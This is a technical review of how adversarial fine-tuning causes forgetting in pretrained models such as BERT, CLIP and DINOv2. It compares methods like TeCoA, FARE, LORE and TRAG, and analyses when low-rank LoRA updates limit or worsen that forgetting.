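Ordinary fine-tuning already causes some forgetting, because the training loss doesn't penalize losing features that the new task doesn't need. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial examples make this worse. Pre-training texts fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and adversarial examples generally fall outside it. To classify them correctly, a network has to learn something that pre-training never covered, so its weights move farther from their pre-trained values. Adversarial fine-tuning also tends to need several times as many training steps, and the weights keep drifting throughout. Forgetting may also do more harm in adversarial training, which overfits easily, because general features help limit overfitting.

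Dong and colleagues tested this on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model has to label as positive or negative. The attacker may replace words with near-synonyms. For a review *x* and its altered version *x̂*, the training loss is

$$-\log q(y \mid x) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

where *q* is the model's predicted distribution over the labels, KL measures how much two distributions differ, and β sets the weight on robustness. With a larger β, the trained weights ended up farther from the pre-trained ones. This links robustness to movement in the weights, but it doesn't show that the movement destroyed anything useful.

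Their remedy, RIFT, keeps the new features informative about the old ones. A frozen copy of the original model reads each unaltered review, while the model in training reads the attacked version. An extra loss then rewards the new model if its features for a review identify that review's original features among those of other reviews in the batch:

$$-\log \frac{\exp f_y(\hat{s}_i, t_i)}{\sum_j \exp f_y(\hat{s}_i, t_j)}$$

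Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the new model's features for attacked review *i*, $t_i$ is the original model's features for the clean review, and $f_y$ is a learned similarity score. All the reviews in the sum have the same label *y*. Without this restriction, the loss would also push reviews with the same label away from each other across the whole feature space, but the classifier needs them close together. Removing it lowered robust accuracy by about one to two points.

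On BERT, ordinary fine-tuning gave 93.1% accuracy on clean text and 38.1% under a genetic attack, which evolves a population of word substitutions. Adversarial fine-tuning gave 74.6% on clean text and 74.8% under attack, and RIFT gave 78.3% and 77.2%. On RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, RIFT raised clean accuracy from 80.1% to 84.2% and robust accuracy from 70.3% to 73.5%. Two older methods that keep the weights near their starting values helped less and sometimes lowered robust accuracy.

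RIFT improved robust accuracy in every comparison across two models, two tasks and two attacks, but only by about one to three points, and each test used 1,000 texts. The gain in clean accuracy is less certain. In another table, Dong and colleagues report 78.1% clean accuracy for BERT with the weight of the RIFT loss set to zero, which should be the same as their adversarial baseline. Against that figure, RIFT added 0.2 points instead of 3.7. BERT and RoBERTa are both self-supervised, so the results are directly relevant to such models, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether either model had lost an ability unrelated to the new task.

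### Forgetting or the price of robustness?

The drop in BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 93.1% to 74.6% does not by itself show whether the model forgot anything, because a network with nothing to forget can have a similar drop. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chen and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points in a network that started from random weights, and by about as much in networks with ordinary self-supervised pre-training.

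A better test of forgetting uses data from outside the new task. If the old task has labels, researchers can measure accuracy on it before and after fine-tuning. A self-supervised backbone usually has no labelled task of its own, so researchers would have to use linear probes on other datasets.

Distance in the weights is easy to compute, but two networks with quite different weights can behave alike, and a small change to certain weights can alter behavior a lot. Distance in the features tracks forgetting more closely, though it depends on which inputs the researchers choose, because a network may keep its features for dogs and lose them for satellite images.

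CLIP makes the test much simpler because it can classify images zero-shot, without training on labelled examples of the categories. Its image encoder and text encoder map images and texts to vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of sentences such as "A photo of a cat" and chooses the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. Researchers can therefore measure CLIP's accuracy on dozens of datasets before and after fine-tuning without fitting a new classifier. The methods below update only the image encoder, so any change in accuracy comes from changes to that encoder.

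### What CLIP loses

*Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey, explains that standard adversarial training breaks the match between image and text vectors on which zero-shot classification depends. TeCoA, the earliest of the methods it covers, tries to preserve this match by using the text vectors in the training loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))/\tau)}$$

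The image encoder φ processes the attacked image *z*, and the frozen text encoder ψ processes a sentence $t_k$ for each class. Training pulls the image towards the sentence for its correct class *y* and away from the others. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, TeCoA originally used two PGD steps, ten epochs and a perturbation budget of 1/255, while later papers often use ten steps and two epochs because this works better. These different training settings make TeCoA scores differ between papers, even on the same test data.

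Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared TeCoA with ordinary fine-tuning and with their own method, PMG-AFT, in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (CVPR 2024). They fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255. The averages below cover TinyImageNet and 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning, and all figures are accuracies in per cent. In the last two rows, the encoder's weights stay frozen and training adjusts only prompts.

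| Method | TinyImageNet, clean | All 16, clean | All 16, PGD-10 | All 16, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.03 | 59.98 | 17.38 | 1.74 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.59 | 54.76 | 13.79 | – |
| TeCoA | 48.83 | 46.99 | 26.96 | 10.33 |
| PMG-AFT | 46.87 | 55.71 | 31.95 | 17.91 |
| TeCoA, prompts only | 44.92 | 28.50 | 18.27 | – |
| PMG-AFT, prompts only | 52.14 | 36.03 | 22.74 | – |

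TeCoA lost 13.0 points of average clean accuracy, compared with 5.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its weights also moved farther from the original ones, as Dong and colleagues had observed in language models. Some of the loss may be a normal effect of making a model robust, since TeCoA also lost 7.2 points on TinyImageNet itself. But most of it was avoidable, because PMG-AFT was more robust than TeCoA and lost only 4.3 points on average, even though its clean accuracy on TinyImageNet was lower.

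PMG-AFT adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. The first keeps the new model's predictions on an attacked image close to the original CLIP's predictions on the same image. The second keeps the new model's predictions on attacked and clean images close to each other. The first term alone raised average clean accuracy from 46.99% to 58.28%, almost back to the original level, but raised robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. Adding the second raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Matching the original model's predictions thus mainly prevents forgetting, and most of the extra robustness comes from the second term.

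Training only prompts leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, yet average clean accuracy with TeCoA fell to 28.50%, compared with 46.99% after full fine-tuning. Removing the prompts would restore the original CLIP, so the knowledge is still there, but the adapted model can't use it. A low-rank update may well do better because it restricts how the layers change, but parameter-efficient methods don't guarantee that a model will keep its clean accuracy just because they train few weights.

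### Holding the features in place

TeCoA's text vectors come from the class names in the fine-tuning data. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that nothing in TeCoA's loss preserves an image's position relative to any other text. The loss also ignores the length of the image vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Systems that connect CLIP to a language model also use the length, so changing it can damage them even when zero-shot classification is unaffected.

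Their method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It searches for the perturbation that moves the image vector as far as possible from its original position, and then trains the encoder to undo the movement:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

If this loss reaches zero, the new encoder gives every training image its original vector, whether or not the image has been attacked. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if an image's vector stays close to the original, its cosine similarity to any text does too. For example, if the vector moves by 5% of its original length, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. A change that small could still reverse a choice between two similar classes, but the bound applies to all texts, not just the names of the ImageNet classes.

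They used TeCoA and FARE to train a larger version of CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on average over 13 other datasets. The attacks are the first two of the four in AutoAttack.

| Method | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | 13 others, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
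| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

With a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA gained 5.3 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, the new task, but lost 13.1 points on the other datasets. On a dataset of car types, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1%. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed these losses. With a training budget of 4/255, FARE was at least as robust as TeCoA on the other datasets and kept 6.9 points more clean accuracy, so at least 6.9 points of TeCoA's loss at that budget were not necessary for robustness.

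FARE can only preserve features for the kinds of image it trains on. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the original CLIP had 62.6% accuracy. FARE reduced this to 25.4% with the smaller training budget, slightly below TeCoA's 26.1%. FARE trains on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects and animals, so the training does little to preserve the encoder's features for land seen from above.

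The FARE loss also controls the vectors of clean images only indirectly. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that with large budgets clean accuracy drops sharply early in training. Adding a fixed penalty for movement of the clean vectors helped, but cost a lot of robustness. Their method, LORE, sets an explicit limit for each image instead:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho \, \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

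In LORE, a small second network assigns each image a penalty weight, and training raises the weight for images whose clean vector has moved beyond the limit. A larger ρ allows more movement, which in tests increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy. In theory, the limit also bounds the change in cosine similarity by 2√ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a value used in one experiment, the bound is 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is far too loose to guarantee that predictions stay the same, so the case for LORE rests on its measured results.

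LORE improves on FARE most at large budgets. Khodabandeh and colleagues tested both on a smaller CLIP model, which averaged 64.0% clean accuracy on 13 unseen datasets before fine-tuning. With a budget of 1/255 for both training and testing, FARE had 60.0% clean and 35.6% robust accuracy, and LORE had 60.5% and 38.7%. At 4/255, FARE had 44.7% and 18.2%, and LORE had 50.2% and 22.5%. Even with the limit in place, LORE lost almost 14 points of clean accuracy at 4/255.

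They also tested DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer that learned from images alone. They fine-tuned the backbone on ImageNet and kept its classification layer fixed, so accuracy depended on whether the new features still worked with that layer. For the base-size model with a training budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was 69.4% with FARE and 80.5% with LORE. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 16.0% with FARE and 21.8% with LORE. This suggests that keeping features close to the originals also works for a model trained without captions. But all the test images came from ImageNet, so the experiment does not show what DINOv2 lost on other kinds of image.

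### Which changes matter most

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) argues that matching features and matching predictions have different weaknesses. FARE penalises movement of the image vector equally in every direction, although some directions hardly affect how an image relates to any text. Methods that match predictions, such as PMG-AFT, penalise movement along the differences between pairs of class sentences, weighted by the probabilities that the original model gives to the two classes. If CLIP is almost sure that a photograph shows one of two dog breeds, nearly the whole penalty falls on the direction that separates those breeds. The encoder can then drift with almost no penalty in directions that would matter for classifying aircraft or flowers.

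The TRAG method uses the frozen text encoder to find the important directions. It calculates how the output vector for a known sentence would respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent its words. A direction in which the output moves twice as far gets twice the penalty. For each image, TRAG then combines the penalties from many sentences, giving more weight to those that the original CLIP scores as relevant.

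Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model on ImageNet with each method and tested it on 16 datasets, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 for both training and testing. Their published averages include ImageNet, which favours methods that train on its labels, so the averages below leave it out. AGFT, a recent competing method, replaces the labels with softened predictions from the original model.

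| Method | ImageNet, clean | 15 others, clean | 15 others, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9 | 65.9 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 55.7 | 48.8 | 26.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.2 | 53.6 | 32.0 |
| FARE | 56.9 | 57.1 | 29.7 |
| AGFT | 59.9 | 56.1 | 33.7 |
| TRAG | 71.2 | 58.8 | 34.7 |

TRAG has the best averages, but its lead over FARE in clean accuracy shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7 when ImageNet is left out. TRAG almost matches the original CLIP on CIFAR-100 (62.3%, compared with 62.6%), while FARE does better on cars, flowers, aircraft and food. The original CLIP had 43.7% accuracy on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, and none of the fine-tuned models exceeded 23%.

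At a perturbation budget of 4/255, TRAG kept 54.6% average clean accuracy over all 16 datasets, compared with 47.7% for FARE and 37.5% for TeCoA. The original CLIP had 65.6%. Better guidance has reduced forgetting considerably since TeCoA, but TRAG still loses about 11 points, and nobody has established how much of that loss is unavoidable if the model is to be robust.

### Looking inside the network

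Accuracy can show that a model has lost an ability, but not what changed inside it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision transformer's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Despite the title, the model was fine-tuned on blurred and noisy images, not on worst-case perturbations. It was also pre-trained with labels, so it was not self-supervised.

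One study fine-tuned separate copies of a network on 10,000 ImageNet images with different levels of blur or noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but did not help with noisy images, and accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images hardly changed. Blurring an image normally changes how widely the network spreads its attention over the patches, and this effect was smaller after training on blur. Training on noise affected attention less.

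Gao and colleagues examined the features by training sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They measured how similar these representations were for an image and its blurred copy. The similarities had nearly the same distribution in the original and fine-tuned networks, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning did not fundamentally change the learned representations.

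The measurement doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it compared two images within the same network rather than the same image across the old and new networks. A fine-tuned network could have replaced many of its features and still represented clean and blurred images about as similarly as before. The training was also mild and used a dataset the network had already been trained to classify, which left little opportunity for forgetting. A more direct test would pass the same clean images through both networks, describe both networks' activity with one shared dictionary, and count the features that disappear after training on PGD attacks.

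## How does a low-rank update limit forgetting, and when does it fail?

A low-rank correction responds to only a few directions in a layer's input, so it leaves the layer's output unchanged for any input without a component in those directions. However, the rank doesn't limit how strongly the correction responds, so training a small number of weights can still cause a lot of forgetting. In ordinary fine-tuning of language models, LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but it can cause more when the learning rate is high or when the model learns several tasks in turn. It is less clear whether LoRA keeps this advantage in adversarial training, which may require larger changes in more directions.

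### What one correction can change

A layer with a LoRA correction computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

*A* turns the input *x* into *r* numbers, the dot products of *x* with the rows of *A*. Each number sets how much of the corresponding column of *B* the correction adds to the output. A number is zero if *x* is at right angles to its row. If all *r* numbers are zero, *x* lies in the null space of *A*, and the layer's output is exactly what it was before fine-tuning.

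Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs whose frozen weights simply copy the input. Give it a rank-one correction of size *s* that multiplies the first input by *s* and adds the result to the second output:

$$BA = s \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of an update limits how many directions it changes, but not the size of the change. Suppose a layer returns its input unchanged, and a rank-one update adds *s* times the first coordinate to the second. The input (0, 3, 4) has no component in the first direction, so its output is (0, 3, 4) for any *s*. The input (1, 0, 0) lies entirely in that direction, and its output, (1, *s*, 0), grows without limit as *s* grows. The input (0.1, 3, 4) has only 2% of its length in the first direction. Its output is (0.1, 3.1, 4) when *s* = 1, but (0.1, 13, 4) when *s* = 100, a change twice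 as long as the input.

In a layer of width 1,024 with a rank-8 correction, the null space has at least 1,016 dimensions. Hardly any real input lies exactly inside it, so the protection is partial and depends on the eight directions in the trained *A*. Under plain gradient descent, each training step changes the rows of *A* by multiples of the layer's inputs on the new task. The correction therefore tends to respond to inputs that resemble the new data at that layer, which puts similar old inputs most at risk.

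*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) analyses the most favourable case, in which a single linear classifier is fine-tuned on inputs assumed to be orthogonal, or nearly so, to the pre-training inputs. If they are exactly orthogonal, the best correction consists only of combinations of fine-tuning inputs. Every pre-training input then lies in the correction's null space, so the classifier's scores for those inputs stay the same.

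They still find forgetting, because they define it as a fall in the normalised margin. This is the smallest lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, divided by the size of the weight matrix. With exact right angles, the lead on old data stays fixed while the matrix grows, so the margin changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}}$$

where ρ is the size of the correction divided by the size of the pre-trained weights. A correction a tenth as large as the weights lowers the margin by 0.5%, and one of equal size lowers it by 29%. No prediction on old data changes in either case. But in a linear classifier the normalised margin also sets a lower bound on the perturbation needed to flip a prediction, so a large correction may make old inputs easier to attack even if their clean accuracy is intact. An attacker can add to an old image the very component that the correction responds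 to.

### How changes build up across layers

A deep network has a separate *A* and *B* in many of its layers. An input may have no component along the first layer's directions but still have one along the second layer's. When one layer's output changes, the next layer's frozen weights mix that change into other directions. In a transformer, attention also spreads the change from one word or image patch to the others. A rank-one correction in every layer can therefore change the final features in many directions.

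In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) model this build-up with a toy network that repeats a single attention head in every layer. They treat the word vectors as particles that move from layer to layer and gather in clusters over many layers. They use any shift in these clusters as a proxy for forgetting.

One result is that, if a correction is small enough, the particles stay near their original clusters up to a threshold depth. If the correction also makes one direction unstable, some particles eventually leave those clusters and form a new arrangement. A correction that looks harmless in a shallow network may therefore cause forgetting in a deeper one.

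The other threshold concerns the size of the update. Random, independent corrections partly cancel across *L* layers, so their combined effect fades in deep networks unless their size grows as fast as √*L*.

For a correction that is the same in every layer, direction matters too. Suppose the head's value matrix, which determines what attention passes on, is symmetric and has one strongest direction. With a symmetric correction, the particles still gather near this direction if

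$$\text{gap} + a > 2\lVert b \rVert + \lVert E \rVert$$

This condition does not include rank. In it, gap is the difference between the matrix's two largest eigenvalues, *a* is how much the correction strengthens the strongest direction, *b* is the part of the correction that turns this direction towards the others, and *E* is the part that acts only among the others.

Experiments on Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model, support parts of this picture. When Koubbi and colleagues added random matrices of rank 4 to 256 to the weights, the model's loss on ordinary text depended on the matrices' magnitude, not their rank. Rank did matter for trained corrections. These overlapped with the strongest directions of the pre-trained value matrices more than random corrections would, and the overlap grew during training at ranks 8 and 32, so LoRA updates are evidently not confined to unused directions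 by default.

The researchers also recorded the first layer whose features differed from the original ones by more than 20%. This was about layer 28 at the start of fine-tuning and about layer 16 at the end. The measure defaults to the last layer if none exceeds 20%, so the starting figure probably means that no layer had yet drifted that far. The toy model is too simple to predict such numbers. It leaves out most of a real transformer, and its general bound on drift grows doubly exponentially with depth.

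### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model, on computer code or mathematics. They trained some models on up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text, and others on a much smaller set of questions with answers. They measured forgetting by averaging each model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science, which were unrelated to the fine-tuning.

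When trained on code, the model clearly forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens, it scored 0.545 on the unrelated tests with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256. After training on questions and answers about code, it scored 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. The two methods were almost level on mathematics. Full fine-tuning scored 0.613 and LoRA 0.616 with raw text, and 0.559 and 0.567 with questions and answers. The raw mathematical text caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, perhaps because it is largely English sentences and so resembles the pre-training data.

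LoRA caused less forgetting partly because it learned less. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 model solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems, and the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3%. Full fine-tuning had reached 21.8% after only 4 billion tokens. But when the training data were questions and answers about code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems (49.8% and 49.7%) and still caused less forgetting. For questions and answers about mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

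Models trained with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, forgot about as much as ordinary fully fine-tuned models. A lower LoRA rank generally meant less learning and less forgetting, so a developer can use the rank to balance the two. However, a rank-256 update is not small. For a square matrix of width 4,096, it trains 12.5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

Biderman and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning on raw code changes the weights. Capturing 90% of the variance in that change required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA typically uses, even at the earliest checkpoint. This does not show that the task needs such a high rank, because adding a little random noise to a weight matrix also produces a high-rank change, and there may be a low-rank solution that full fine-tuning doesn't find.

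### New directions in the weights

LoRA can match the accuracy of full fine-tuning and still change the weights in a different way, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$ and changes the output along one direction $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the piece's strength, as *s* did in the three-dimensional example.

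Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest output directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the output directions of the original matrix. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the ten closely matched an original direction, but after LoRA, some resembled none of them. The researchers call these "intruder dimensions". A direction can differ this much from all the originals because a layer has so many dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a vector can have a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with every original direction. Intruder dimensions appeared in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, but not in a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048.

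Models with more intruder dimensions tended to show more forgetting. The rank correlation was 0.97 across RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. In the RoBERTa models, the number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task.

An intervention gave stronger evidence that the intruders are a cause of forgetting. The researchers reduced the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix and changed nothing else. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting this value to 30% removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. The other two-thirds may come from weaker intruders or from something else.

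When RoBERTa learned a single task, LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning even at equal accuracy, so the advantage that Biderman and colleagues observed isn't just a result of learning less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA produced many intruders and caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. This complicates Biderman and colleagues' advice to use the highest rate at which training stays stable, especially since they found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Forgetting also depended on the constant α in LoRA's scaling factor, α/*r*. Models forgot more with α fixed at 8 than with α set to twice the rank, although their accuracy on the new task was the same.

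LoRA's advantage also reversed when models learned several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. They tested the models on each earlier task with a newly trained classifier, so the results reflect damage to the features. LoRA models lost accuracy on earlier tasks much faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and the lowest ranks did worst.

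Biderman and colleagues found that lower ranks cause less forgetting, which seems to contradict that result, but they trained only one correction per model. Six merged corrections of rank 8 can have a combined rank of 48, and each adds its own intruder dimensions. Developers can avoid this by storing each task's correction separately and leaving the original weights unchanged.

### Restraining the correction

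LoRA's usual training loss contains nothing that protects old abilities. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for this purpose in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. Their method, LaLoRA, first estimates how sensitive the old loss is to each LoRA weight. It then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^0\right)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a LoRA weight, $\theta_i^0$ is its starting value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the squared gradient of the loss on data that stand in for the pre-training data. It approximates the curvature of the old loss, so moving a weight costs more where the old loss would rise steeply. *B* is still zero when the method computes these gradients, which makes the gradients for *A* zero too. As the formulas stand, then, the penalty restrains only *B*: it limits what the correction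 adds to the output, not which inputs it responds to.

Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems using LoRA with rank 16. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems, in per cent. MIGU trains only weights associated with large outputs. MiLoRA initialises the low-rank update from the components of the pre-trained matrix with the smallest singular values. The L2 penalty treats all LoRA weights as equally important.

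| Method | Old abilities | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| MiLoRA | 62.3 | 24.2 |
| MIGU, set to preserve | 63.8 | 25.3 |
| L2 penalty, set to preserve | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, set to preserve | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, set to learn | 63.5 | 25.3 |

LaLoRA could keep at least four points more of the old accuracy than plain LoRA while losing little accuracy in mathematics. (The paper's text gives 65.9% for LaLoRA in one place, but 64.9% fits the reported four-point gain.) The L2 penalty kept slightly more of the old accuracy than LaLoRA but improved mathematics much less, which shows the value of estimating which weights matter. LaLoRA's lead over MIGU is less convincing, because MIGU kept 0.3 points more of the old accuracy while scoring 25.3% on mathematics, and mathematics scores varied by one or two points between runs.

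The test setup also gave LaLoRA some advantage, because the data used to estimate sensitivity came from the same three datasets used to measure forgetting. A penalty based on just one of them still reduced forgetting on all three, so the benefit extends somewhat beyond the data used to compute the penalty.

Another approach limits the size of the correction directly. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) train the correction's singular values as separate parameters. After each update, they lower any value above a ceiling to that ceiling. The ceiling is a chosen quantile of the pre-trained matrix's own singular values, so it adapts to each layer's scale. In the three-dimensional example, this would limit *s*.

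To motivate the ceiling, Wi and Park point to a RoBERTa model whose LoRA correction grew during fine-tuning while its accuracy on pre-training text fell. Longer training alone could explain both trends, so the intervention by Shuttleworth and colleagues is better evidence that strong new directions cause forgetting. Wi and Park report that clipping reduced forgetting and improved accuracy on new tasks.

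A third option is to choose where the correction starts. PiSSA, a LoRA variant designed for fast learning, starts from the strongest rank-one pieces of the pre-trained matrix, while MiLoRA starts from the weakest, on the assumption that the old task hardly uses them. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in *Least but not Last* on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, apparently with labels. They fine-tuned it on Caltech101, a dataset of varied objects, starting from 32 of the 768 pieces at a time.

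Forgetting was worst at both ends of the range and lowest in between, while accuracy on the new task reached a similar maximum. The result for the weakest pieces is surprising, since removing them from the original network did little harm. But these pieces only set the starting values of *A* and *B*. Training can then rotate the correction into other directions, and Quercia and colleagues found that training the weakest pieces also altered the strongest ones. A good starting point therefore doesn't keep the correction away from important directions. Koubbi and colleagues point to variants of LoRA that project the update away from directions the pre-trained weights already use, which would restrict its direction during training as well as at the start.

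### Why adversarial training may be different

None of these studies trained on adversarial examples, and most of the evidence comes from language models. The null-space argument holds for any training data, but adversarial training could affect the size of the correction and the directions it needs.

Adversarial training will probably cause more forgetting than ordinary training at the same rank if it makes the LoRA update larger. Dong and colleagues found that it made weight changes larger in language models. A lower rank would not necessarily prevent the extra forgetting, just as training only prompts did not protect CLIP's clean accuracy.

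The new inputs are also unlikely to be orthogonal to the old ones. Adversarial images look almost the same as ordinary photographs. At least in the early layers, *A* would therefore be trained on inputs that closely resemble the pre-training data, and old images would be far from its null space.

Rank may also limit how much robustness LoRA can provide. Suppose a frozen layer passes on small perturbations in 100 independent directions, and robustness requires the layer to block all of them. The LoRA update must then cancel the frozen weights in each direction, which takes a rank of at least 100, and a rank-8 update can cancel them in at most eight. Other layers could partly compensate, and weakening the perturbations may be enough. But the network may also use these directions to recognise old classes, in which case blocking them would itself cause forgetting.

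The weight change needed for robustness may be sparse rather than low-rank, as assumed by SAFT, an adversarial fine-tuning method that trains selected individual weights. If so, a low-rank update might preserve old features mainly because it adds little robustness, and comparing its forgetting with that of full fine-tuning would be informative only if both models had equal robust accuracy.

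## How is adversarial training run with low-rank updates, and what does it save?

Adversarial training with LoRA attacks the model in the usual way but updates only the output layer and the two thin matrices beside each frozen weight matrix. On a standard vision transformer, this cuts the number of weights stored for each task by about 95%. Robust accuracy is usually one to eight points lower than after full fine-tuning. LoRA saves much less computation than storage, because most of the computation goes into the attack. One group measured a training time about 25% shorter than for full fine-tuning, while another found that LoRA made each training step 46% slower.

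### One training step

Each step starts with an attack on the model as it currently stands, including the correction learned so far. The image passes through the frozen weights and the corrections together, and PGD then needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If *g* is the gradient with respect to the output of a layer with input *x*, the layer passes back

$$\nabla_x L = (W_0 + BA)^\top g$$

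The frozen weights therefore take part in every attack step in both directions. Freezing them means only that training doesn't change them.

Attacking the original network instead would require less care but produce the wrong examples. Suppose a classifier's score is *w* · *x*, the frozen weights are (1, −0.5), and training has added the correction (−1.5, 0), so the current weights are (−0.5, −0.5). An attacker wants to lower the score and can change each coordinate of the input by at most 0.1. Using only the frozen weights, the attacker would add (−0.1, 0.1), which does not change the current score. The best attack on the current weights adds (0.1, 0.1) and lowers the score by 0.1.

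After the last PGD step, the attacked image goes through the network once more, and training computes gradients for the two LoRA matrices:

$$\nabla_B L = g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^\top g\, x^\top$$

Full fine-tuning would compute the gradient $g x^\top$, which is as large as $W_0$. In low-rank training, the optimiser updates *A*, *B* and the output layer, and the next batch's attack targets the updated model.

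In the very first step, *B* is still zero, so the attack targets the original backbone with an untrained output layer on top.

Yuan and colleagues attack each batch with ten PGD steps and train only on the attacked images. Their learning rate is 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA rate calls for some caution because Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning when the learning rate is high.

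*AutoLoRa* uses LoRA to stabilize adversarial training. It reports that the gradients for clean and adversarial accuracy point in quite different directions, which makes training unstable, so it trains the LoRA branch on the clean objective and the backbone on the adversarial one. This may help with stability, but the method isn't parameter-efficient because all the backbone's weights still change.

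### LoFT: low-rank updates for self-supervised models

In *LoFT*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2024) start from a self-supervised model, leave adversarial training until fine-tuning, and use LoRA for the update. LoFT trains 1% to 5% as many weights as the pre-trained model contains. Pre-training and fine-tuning together took 9.44 hours, about a third as long as the best earlier method. Fu and colleagues report that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.41% to 83.38% and robust accuracy from 45.04% to 58.44%.

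The earlier method is almost certainly DynACL, which pre-trains a network adversarially. Luo and colleagues report exactly 77.41% and 45.04% for DynACL with a frozen ResNet-18 backbone and a linear layer trained on clean images. The training time they report, 29.4 hours, is also 3.1 times LoFT's.

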